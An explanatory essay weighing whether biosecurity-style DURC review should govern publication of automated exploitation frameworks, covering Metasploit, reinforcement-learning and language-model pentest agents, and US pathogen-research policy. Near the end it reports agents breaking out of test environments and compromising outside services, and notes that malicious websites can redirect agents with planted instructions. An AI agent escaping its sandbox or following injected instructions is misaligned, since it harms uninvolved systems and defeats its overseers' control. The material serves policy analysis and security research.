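# Should biosecurity-style research review govern the publication of automated exploitation frameworks?

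## What automated exploitation frameworks do

An automated exploitation framework is a program that selects and launches ready-made attack code against a computer with little or no human direction. Researchers write these frameworks to make security testing faster and cheaper, and some publish them for anyone to download. The question is whether researchers should have to pass a review before publishing a framework, like the one US life-science policy sets out for dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning research whose results could be misapplied, with little or no change, to cause serious harm. The answer depends largely on which parts of a framework are new and which were already available to anyone.

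### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary definition includes weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code. Rapid7, the security company that maintains Metasploit, gives weak passwords as a simple example in its *Glossary*. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not allow. It typically carries a payload, which is more code that runs on the target after the exploit works and gives the attacker some control over the machine.

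When software makers learn of a flaw, they normally issue a patch to correct it, but the patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it. An exploit for a flaw patched years ago can still work against a computer that was never updated, so collections of old exploits keep much of their value.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Schwartz (2018) describes the usual steps in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, an honours thesis at the University of Queensland. Testers first gather information, mostly with scanners that list the machines on a network and the software on each that outsiders can reach. They look for a vulnerability there and run an exploit against it. If the exploit works, they repeat the process from the machine they have just entered until they reach their target part of the network. They then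 report the steps they took, and the administrators fix the vulnerabilities. The repetition matters because most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would, according to NIST's entry on *penetration testing*.

NIST also describes testers as "using the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". Hu (2021), in the master's thesis *Automated Penetration Testing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the customer's consent the biggest difference between a tester and an intruder. Testers also choose methods that they can control and that do no damage. However, an exploit runs the same way with or without consent.

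### Metasploit

Metasploit is the baseline for judging any framework. It is an open-source collection of exploits and supporting tools that testers run from a single environment. The project started in 2003, and Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Metasploit is built from modules, which are standalone pieces of code that each add a function to the program. Some modules contain exploits, while others scan networks or collect information from a machine after a break-in. Packaging exploits in this standard form makes automation much easier. Somebody who finds a loose exploit on the internet may have to read the code and adapt it before it is useful, while Metasploit's modules have a common interface that a script can operate as well as a person can.

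Rapid7 maintains Metasploit together with volunteers. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026) counted 139 new modules and 66 contributors, 41 of whom were adding code for the first time. The company also sells a commercial edition, Metasploit Pro, and its *Getting Started with Metasploit* describes weekly updates with new modules. The public stock of packaged exploits therefore grows year-round, whether or not developers of automated frameworks publish their own work.

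Defenders want attack code because, as Schwartz points out, a scanner can report that a machine appears to have a vulnerability, but testing the vulnerability takes an exploit. A security team that runs the exploit learns whether an intruder could get in that way and can decide what to repair first. Rapid7 also recommends Metasploit for managing security assessments and improving security awareness.

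Schwartz distinguishes between a technical level, which is finding and developing exploits, and a tactical level, which is deciding which exploit to launch. Metasploit handles the technical level and leaves the tactical level to its user. This has already made security testing more accessible to non-experts, but the tactical level still requires training, and trained people are scarce. Schwartz cites a Cisco estimate of more than a million unfilled security jobs worldwide in 2015, and *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) cites an estimate of 4.8 million for 2024. Automated exploitation frameworks take over the tactical decision, and their developers usually give the shortage as the reason for building them.

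### How a program learns to choose

Attempts to automate the decision predate the current interest in machine learning. Early systems drew an attack graph, in which each point is a condition of the network and each line between points is a known exploit, and searched it for a route to the target. The security company Core Security has used automated attack planning in a commercial product since 2010. An attack graph requires a complete description of the network in advance, which a real attacker seldom has. Later researchers replaced the complete description with probabilities, but they then needed to estimate how likely each exploit was to succeed, and such estimates go out of date as software changes.

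Schwartz turned to reinforcement learning because it does not need those figures. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action from a fixed list. The action changes the situation, and the agent receives the new state and a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many steps, the agent builds up a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state.

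The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. If r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following, and so on, the quantity to maximise is

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ were one half, a reward that came one step later would be worth half as much. Hu, Beuran and Tan (2020), in a paper also called *Automated Penetration Testing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, justify the discount on the grounds that rewards are more uncertain the further off they are. E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, which is needed because the same action can succeed one time and fail another. Adding up future rewards also lets the agent prefer a step that gains nothing by itself if that step makes a larger reward possible later.

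When the task is choosing an exploit module, the state is what the attacker knows so far: which machines are present, what software the scans have revealed, and which machines the attacker already controls. An action is running a scan or launching one module. The reward reflects success, and in Schwartz's version it depends on the value of the machine the agent has broken into. The agent collects more reward when it launches modules suited to the software its scans have found, and training strengthens the connection between those scan results and those modules.

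Training these agents takes many attempts, and few people would offer a working network for them. Schwartz therefore built a simulator, and found that the agents could discover the best routes through small simulated networks but that the method did not scale to large ones. Training produces a table or neural network that ranks actions by how well they are likely to turn out. The exploits are stored separately from this ranking. Schwartz's simulator did not need working exploits, because it represents each one as a list entry with some chance of succeeding.

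### DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL

Isao Takaesu, of Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, connected this kind of learning to Metasploit in a tool called DeepExploit. Takaesu presented it in 2018 in the Arsenal, the tool-demonstration programme of the Black Hat security conference in the United States, and the AI Village at the DEF CON hacker conference listed it as an exhibit. Takaesu (2019) describes it in the abstract for a talk, *Deep Exploit*, as a fully automated penetration-testing tool. It examines the points at which a server accepts connections and launches an exploit suited to what it finds, at best succeeding on the first attempt. It can then attack machines on the internal network through that server. Takaesu expected DeepExploit to save testers time, to become more accurate with use, and to let security officers find weak points in their own servers before somebody else did.

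DeepExploit carries out a whole penetration test, from gathering information to writing the report, but according to Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, it uses machine learning at only two stages. During information gathering, machine learning helps to identify the software on the target, for example from the way a web server responds. During the main exploitation stage, reinforcement learning guides the choice of attack, and DeepExploit then generates commands for Metasploit to execute. The remaining stages are ordinary programming. DeepExploit's abstract says that it "can learn how to exploitation by itself", but it learns to match descriptions of software with modules that other people have written, rather than to work out new ways of breaking into computers. Patel and Almaiah similarly describe it as an agent trained to select Metasploit modules based on banners, the short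 texts with which network services identify themselves. They add that it did not generalise beyond the targets on which it had trained.

AutoPentest-DRL, from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, plans a route through a whole network, whereas DeepExploit identifies the software on a server and queries Metasploit for a suitable attack. In the design that Hu and colleagues first described in 2020, an existing open-source program takes a description of the network and the known vulnerabilities on its machines and turns it into an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's final goal at the root and the earlier steps branching out from it. A conventional search algorithm then finds all the routes that lead to the goal. Learning is used only in the last step, when a trained neural network picks the most feasible route. The state is the attacker's current position in the tree,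 and an action is a move to the next point.

Here too, other software must carry out the planned route. Hu and colleagues planned to connect the framework to existing attack tools, including Metasploit, rather than build their own. They had not finished the connection when they published the paper, so the 2020 framework could suggest an attack but not perform it. Hu's March 2021 thesis, which gives the framework its name, reports that the connection is complete. A standard scanner collects information from a real network, the trained part selects the route, and Metasploit and other tools execute the attack.

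The intended users were teachers and students of computer security. Students learning to attack could follow the routes the framework suggests. Students learning to defend could practise against it, so course organisers would not have to find skilled people to act as attackers. But once connected to Metasploit, the software can attack real networks as well as practice ones, and Hu presents the ability to work on real systems as an achievement of the project.

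Both frameworks choose among exploits that other people have already written and packaged for publicly known vulnerabilities. The learned part can select an exploit only if Metasploit has a module for it, and the exploit will fail if the machine's owner has installed the patch. But the frameworks may find a new route through several machines by combining old exploits in an order nobody had thought of for that network. Finding such routes is much of what customers pay human testers to do. A person who downloads such a framework therefore gets some of a tester's judgement as well as Metasploit's exploits, though how useful that judgement is has to be measured.

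### Language-model agents

Most newer frameworks let a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, decide what to do. In a language-model agent, the model chooses each step and acts through software tools. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected 81 papers in this field. Only two date from 2023, compared with 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

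The loop resembles the one in reinforcement learning, but it uses text. The model receives a description of the task and of what the agent has found so far, then writes the next step. Surrounding software executes that step and returns the output to the model. PentestGPT, an early system, lacked this software, so the model reasoned about the attack while a human operator typed in the commands and reported the results. Later developers gave the model direct use of tools and a memory for earlier results, and some divided the work among several agents. He and colleagues list one design in which a planning model makes the plan and specialised agents carry it out, much as AutoPentest-DRL chooses a route and Metasploit executes it.

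In practice, the frameworks differ in how they acquire the ability to choose. The makers of DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL had to train this ability on targets or on descriptions of networks, and such training transfers poorly. Patel and Almaiah call the gap between simulation and reality the recurring weakness of the approach, because an agent trained in simulation rarely copes with the exact banners and tool outputs of a live machine. A language model already has broad knowledge of computer security from its general training, and it can read an unfamiliar banner as text. It needs no further training on the task, so the agent's builder writes instructions and connects tools instead.

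The model is therefore replaceable. Many of the systems in the survey have run on models from several companies, and when a stronger model comes out, an operator can switch to it and get a better agent with little or no change to the rest of the code. Switching to a weaker model can make a competent agent nearly useless. Patel and Almaiah report that small and medium-sized models often describe an attack correctly but then fail to carry it out through tools.

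Language-model agents are no longer entirely distinct from reinforcement-learning agents, because some recent ones use a language model that was itself trained by reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, with rewards that a computer can check automatically. These tasks are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves a successful break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. He and colleagues see this as a shift from imitating human experts to improving through reward, and they report that it has enabled agents to discover previously undocumented attack strategies. They also describe agents that generate exploits as well as run them, so some language-model agents are not limited to what is already in the library, as DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL are.

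PentestChain, the framework that Patel and Almaiah present, uses a fixed, manually written table to choose the Metasploit module for software that it recognises. It consults a language model about the choice only when the table has no entry. A small model that runs on the operator's own computer is enough, because the attack seldom depends on it. For well-known software, a lookup table can therefore do the job for which DeepExploit trained a neural network, so whether a framework uses machine learning is a poor guide to how much it can do.

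These designs also differ in what their published code contains. DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL include the learned policy for choosing actions, which doesn't change until someone retrains it. The code for an agent that works through instructions alone contains the instructions and the connections to tools, but most of the agent's skill is in a model that another company supplies and regularly replaces. Such an agent can become considerably more capable a year after its release without any change to its published code.

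## How biosecurity reviews research that could be misused

Biosecurity covers the measures that keep dangerous biological agents, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from people who would use them to cause harm. The US government has reviewed some of the biology research it funds for this risk since 2012, and has changed the rules several times, most recently in July 2026. The changes matter to anyone who wants to copy the review for software, because the older rules mostly attached conditions to risky research, whereas under the current policy the government refuses to fund some of it. Neither the older rules nor the current policy gives a government body a general power to decide what scientists may publish.

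### What counts as dual-use research of concern

Research is dual-use when people could apply its results for good or for harm, which is true of much of microbiology. Knowing how a virus enters human cells helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone make the virus more infectious. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the small part of this work that the government thought worth reviewing. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, gives the 2014 policy's definition of DURC as life-science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that somebody could directly misapply. The misuse must also pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences, to public health and safety, agriculture, animals, the environment, materiel or national security.

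Each condition limits which research falls under review. Reviewers must reasonably expect the research to produce something that could be misused, so a remote chance of misuse is not enough. The word "directly" excludes findings that would need years of further work before they could hurt anyone. The requirement of broad consequences excludes research that endangers only the people in one laboratory, although other safety rules would still apply.

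The definition includes knowledge as well as germs. GAO gives the example of experiments in 2001 that created a strain of mousepox able to defeat vaccines and existing immunity. Mousepox does not threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, and some scientists feared that terrorists could use the published techniques to make vaccine-resistant smallpox. Laboratory security cannot prevent that kind of misuse. The US reviews also cover biosafety, the prevention of accidental infections and leaks.

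Much of the debate has been about gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations happen constantly in nature, and scientists also induce them to learn how viruses evolve. The controversial experiments are the few that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread.

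### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people but does not spread efficiently between them. By 2011 two teams with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had genetically modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such experiments often use ferrets in place of people because the two have similar respiratory systems. Sander Herfst, Ron Fouchier and colleagues in Rotterdam sent their paper to *Science*. Masaki Imai, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and colleagues, working mainly at the University of Wisconsin, sent theirs to *Nature*.

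The papers identified the types of mutation that could make H5N1 airborne. According to two of the publications that GAO reviewed, this mattered because the same changes could arise naturally. A laboratory that knew the mutations could look for them in samples from infected birds and give an early warning. But publishing the full methods would also help a hostile reader make the virus.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back during the debate that followed. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of both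 papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the Rotterdam one. It concluded that the revised versions did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations might improve surveillance. Both papers were published in full that year.

The dispute showed how little a review can do once the work is finished. NIH had already paid for the experiments and the modified viruses already existed, so the board could not reduce the danger of a laboratory accident. It could affect only the text, which editors and referees had already read. Leaving out the methods would also have required a system for sharing them with the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, and none existed. The board's judgement of the danger was also unstable, and it reversed its advice on the same experiments within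 four months. It did so partly because the researchers had revised and clarified their papers, and a third of the voting members still objected to one of them.

Review at the proposal stage avoids some of this, since a funder can ask for a different experiment before anyone has done the dangerous one. However, reviewers must then judge the experiment without knowing its results.

### The rules from 2012 to 2024

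The government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, while the board was still reconsidering the papers. The policy required federal agencies to search the life-science research they funded, or were considering funding, for DURC. Reviewers first checked whether a project involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, and whether they expected it to produce at least one of seven listed effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. If both were true, they asked whether the project met the definition of DURC. A project that did needed a risk mitigation plan covering how the researchers would do the work and how they would communicate their results. If a plan could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could classify the research, withdraw the money or ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily.

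A companion policy in September 2014 required universities and other research institutions to set up an institutional review entity, a committee that examined their own researchers' projects, if they received federal money for life sciences and worked with any of the 15 agents. This leaves the first judgement to people who understand the experiment but also work for the institution that benefits from the grant.

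In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In 2017, the government replaced the pause with an additional layer of review for any project that researchers expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" pathogen with pandemic potential. The funding agency's parent department had to examine these proposals before the agency could fund them. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, ever set up such a process. Its reviewers used eight criteria, including whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether the researchers could respond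 properly to an accident.

In practice, it was hard to tell which studies these rules covered. In one NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight other coronaviruses and inserted them into a single bat coronavirus. The altered virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered this study and that HHS should have reviewed it under the 2017 rules. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly concluded that the study did not meet the criteria of either policy.

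In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC rules and the 2017 rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 covered DURC, with a longer list of agents than before, and required review by both the institution and the funding agency. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and added a review by the federal department. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, gave the new policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times*. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the research under review.

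The 2024 policy never took effect. Institutions had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the new one would have covered. NIH meanwhile stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and suspended existing projects. The replacement arrived more than ten months after the early September 2025 deadline.

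### What the earlier reviews changed

Few figures exist on the results of these reviews, and those that do concern funding. GAO found that NIH had referred four projects for department-level review since 2018. Researchers modified or removed parts of three to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. In two of the four cases, the reviewers recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but also concluded that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same scientific question.

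Four projects in about seven years is a small number. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents listed in the DURC policies. The two figures come from different rules, and most work on a listed agent does not enhance it, so the gap does not prove that NIH missed dangerous projects. The count also leaves out experiments that NIH's infectious-disease institute let applicants remove or redesign instead of sending them up for review. Some scientists may also have chosen safer projects from the start. Critics nevertheless took the record as a sign of weakness. Reason (2025) reports their long-standing argument that successive policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

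The DURC policies required plans for communicating results, so reviews may have led authors to cut or reword some papers, but the public record doesn't include even a rough count of these changes. HHS agencies reported to the White House, but not to the public, the outcomes of their DURC reviews and the steps they took to reduce risk. GAO recommended that HHS publish more of this information, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The best-documented attempt to change a publication is therefore still the H5N1 case, in which the authors revised their papers and the journals published them in full.

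### The policy of July 2026

The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops their approach of starting from a list of agents and applies to research with any biological agent, depending on what the research could lead to. Its main category is dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

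- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules;
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or better able to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
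- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious damage to agriculture or the economy. The outcomes resemble the seven effects in the old DURC rules, but research with one of those effects went to review, whereas the government now will not fund it. The H5N1 teams set out to make a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, so a US agency would very probably have to reject the same proposal today, and no one would need to decide whether to redact the paper.

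Research in a related category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, is still reviewed. This is research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes. Specialists in the field would have to see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, so one that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. An agency may fund this research after an independent board has examined it to make sure it does not belong in the prohibited category.

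The process starts with the lead researcher, who must decide before applying for federal money whether the proposed work falls into either category and confirm the decision in writing, even if it falls into neither. The researcher must consider risks from information as well as physical and biological risks. An official appointed by the institution for this purpose must certify that the application is accurate.

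If the answer may be yes, the researcher takes the proposal to the institutional review entity, a committee that now needs at least five members with enough expertise to judge such research and no conflicts of interest. The researcher and the committee do an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application goes to the funding agency. If the agency is interested, the researcher and the committee must then write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must describe changes that will keep the experiments from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, and safeguards such as tighter cybersecurity and restricted laboratory access. It may also include telling journals about the project before submitting a manuscript.

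The agency sends these documents to the independent board, a single body for the whole government. Its members are officials and specialists in fields that include microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and they too must have no conflicts of interest. The board should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable". An expedited review takes at most 30 days but is available only when the likely benefits exceed the risks and the research is either needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security. The board makes a recommendation, and the agency decides whether to fund the project. The board is independent mainly of the applicants, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it.

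After the grant is awarded, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the committee, the institution's appointed official and the funding agency within 24 hours.

This process relies on honest answers at the start, so the board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, though it does not have to audit any. A researcher or institution that makes a false attestation, or fails to recognise and report prohibited work, can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Funding agreements must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money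 from people who obtained it by deception.

### The limits of the policy

The U.S. government enforces the policy through federal funding. An institution that accepts any federal funding for life sciences must evaluate all its life-science research and report risky privately funded projects to the government every year. A company or laboratory that takes no federal funding is not required to do this, although the government "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar procedures and may count a refusal against it if it later seeks federal money. The government acknowledges that stopping all such risky research in the country would require further legislation.

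US law already controls some pathogens regardless of who funds the research. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who wants to possess certain dangerous agents and toxins must register with the government, which can fine people who break the rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that 8,599 individuals and 226 institutions and other entities had registered by 2023. The programme controls physical samples, whereas the DURC rules also tried to address the knowledge gained from research.

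Control over publication is looser still. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" subjecting such manuscripts to stricter checks than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks about the risks, authors must describe their precautions and any information restrictions attached to the grant. A funder can therefore influence a paper through grant terms set years earlier, but the policy does not require anyone to approve the finished manuscript. Requiring developers of automated exploitation frameworks to get permission before publishing would go further.

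The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including writing software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a "country of concern" or a foreign institution or person on a government list. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives the group no power to review or stop software.

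Under the policy, federal agencies may not fund life-science research in countries of concern. Before funding it elsewhere abroad, they must check that the local institution can provide adequate oversight. These restrictions depend on who does the work and where, so they can exclude projects that would raise no concern in an American laboratory.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

If the policy's deadlines are counted from 20 July, the board was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' detailed guidance by 17 November. By 16 January 2027, institutions must establish their committees and appoint the responsible official, and agencies must put the compliance terms into their grants and contracts. The guidance deadline is inconsistent, because one passage gives agencies 180 days and another gives them 120. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*,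 a summary for a federation of biology societies, counts from the public release on 28 July, which would make the deadlines about a week later.

By early December 2026, the government had adopted the ban on funding, but much of the review procedure was not yet due. The deadlines for the board and the guidance had passed, but it is unclear whether the agencies met them. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the 2025 suspensions in place until the board and the agency's own requirements existed. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the suspended projects as paused and listed no new requirements. Anyone who proposes the full procedure as a model is therefore relying on a design that has no track record yet.

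### Criticism and the government's reply

Scientists who disagree about how strictly to regulate pathogen research have made similar complaints about the policy's wording. Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, says officials could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. He supports tighter rules and graded the 2024 policy highly, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition to regulation. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further, saying she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease. Before the policy came out, experts had already called the wording of the May 2025 order vague and overly broad, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School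 of Public Health reported at the time.

The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight of pathogen research but objects to the breadth of the prohibited categories. ASM (2026) argues that shutting down this work would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see the government invest in facilities and training that make the research safe. Before the policy appeared, the Congressional Research Service had pointed out that heavier oversight could push research towards countries with more permissive rules.

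The 2025 suspensions give some idea of what broad wording can catch. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. The suspensions came after the executive order but before the new policy existed, and the board could still clear many of the projects.

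ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes the new policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The office says the policy is not intended to stop researchers from conducting or publishing basic and applied research, and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defends the ban in an opinion article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). He argues that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders must all answer for the risks they take.

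Much of the complaint about vagueness is justified, although one policy is easier to find and follow than four. Funding depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" of an outcome and a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, and the policy doesn't quantify either. A footnote makes the ban less absolute by adding that reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm. The old lists left out some dangerous agents, but a researcher could look up whether a pathogen was on them. Under the new rules, the researcher has to predict what an expert board will think, and can lose five years of funding for a wrong guess. A cautious scientist might reasonably drop a borderline project that the board would have approved. The policy leaves the board to write its own criteria, which could remove some of this uncertainty.

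But clearer wording would not settle how to weigh the benefits. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, seven agreed that the riskiest gain-of-function research had advanced scientific knowledge. The eight were evenly divided on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. The evidence of harm is just as contested. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, but one of the experts considered it responsible for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

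## The case for reviewing frameworks before publication

The biosecurity rules apply only to the life sciences, but several researchers have proposed something similar for software. They argue that anyone who downloads an offensive agent can aim it at people who never agreed to a test, and that its authors lose control over what it can do once a better language model comes out. They also have evidence that few authors report any precaution against misuse.

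### Carrying the DURC criteria over to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, proposed treating research on language models as DURC. They start from a 2004 definition by the US National Research Council, which closely resembles the one in the 2014 policy, and see nothing in it that limits it to biology. They do not want to include everything that has a harmful use, since it would be strange to hold the maker of a kitchen knife responsible for a stabbing. They suggest narrowing the concept, for example by requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

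In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the H5N1 papers, listed seven kinds of result that should raise concern. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote each one for language models.

| Biosecurity criterion | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Helps people do harm, for example through disinformation, deepfakes or stronger cyberattacks |
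| Disrupts immunity or weakens a vaccine | Develops faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking tools |
| Makes an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Behaves in unpredictable or undetectable ways, with no robust means of control |
| Makes an agent more stable or better able to spread | Disguises malicious code or intent, and produces harmful text faster than people can control it |
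| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Cuts the cost of misuse, so that more people can attempt it |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people and professions depend on the model, so that abuse does more damage |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Leads to new kinds of harm, or automates known ones such as phishing and writing malicious code |

Security tools protect a network somewhat as immunity protects a body, so it makes sense to worry about research that defeats them. The criterion on hosts fits less well, because a laboratory can test which animals a modified virus infects, whereas the cost of misusing a model depends on the price of computing and on what other developers have already released.

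The rewritten criteria also cover much more than the originals, which picked out a few experiments from a large field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on language models and generative AI in general can count as DURC. That is too broad to show which exploitation frameworks need review. Metasploit also makes attacks easier, so it would meet the rewritten criterion on hosts about as easily as DeepExploit. A reviewer would still need a threshold of harm, which the list does not include.

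Grinbaum and Adomaitis say the label need not bring rigid regulation and might lead to voluntary commitments or an industry body. They first recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse and having independent testers try to make a model cause harm, with the results published alongside the model. They also want rules for sharing responsibility among the people who design, train, sell and use a system, so that researchers are not held responsible for everything it might do. None of the recommendations gives a board the power to stop a publication.

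Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the approach has drawbacks. Restrictions could hinder open science and be hardest for less established researchers to follow. The biosecurity guidelines had little lasting effect on science, partly because they asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. Private companies pay for most work on large models, so a government cannot control it through grants, and developers can work in another country. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that the approach may lack "teeth", but they still see symbolic and political value in treating language models as dual-use research of concern, because it would acknowledge how much the technology affects society and set terms for debating it.

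### Why agents might need more control than Metasploit

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (July 2026), Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien in Vienna and Jasmin Wachter of the University of Klagenfurt argue that hacking agents are indeterminate in their behaviour, their impact and their users. Happe and Cito build such agents themselves. They published one of the first papers on penetration testing with language models in 2023 and later developed a prototype called cochise.

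An agent built on a language model can behave differently each time it runs, whereas Metasploit gives much the same result if the target has not changed. The model may also generate a made-up reason for an action after taking it, which makes an accident hard to investigate. Above all, whoever runs the agent can replace the model. Happe and colleagues report that cochise improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. An author's judgement that an agent is too weak to be dangerous can therefore become outdated.

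An agent's impact cannot be determined because it has no particular target. A researcher who writes an exploit for one flaw can tell the software maker privately and wait for a patch before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Happe and colleagues compare writing an agent to teaching students penetration testing. The agent learns general methods, so its author has no single company to warn and no patch to wait for. An agent can also attack something its operator did not choose, for example if a malicious website contains instructions that redirect it. Happe and colleagues also cite incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents broke out of test environments and compromised outside services. Those companies were evaluating their own models, so the incidents are evidence of unpredictable behaviour but not of harm from a published framework.

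It is unclear how many people will use a framework or how skilled they will be. A human tester normally spends years in training and learns professional ethics in the process. Someone who pays for a language model by use can skip both, and may not recognize when the agent is doing something dangerous.

Each of these properties has precedents. Some automated testing tools find flaws nobody predicted, but they need expensive equipment and produce only a report. A vulnerability scanner can have unforeseen effects in a power plant, but few people can get access to such a plant. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but its modules are curated and its operator chooses the target. Happe and colleagues argue that in such cases limits on some properties make up for the lack of limits on another, and that agents are new because all the limits weaken at once.

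The argument from indeterminacy fits language-model agents much better than classical reinforcement-learning frameworks such as DeepExploit and AutoPentest-DRL, which have fixed policies and a fixed set of exploits. These frameworks may let more people run attacks, but so did Metasploit. A rule based on indeterminacy would therefore exempt most of them, or at least require a lighter review.

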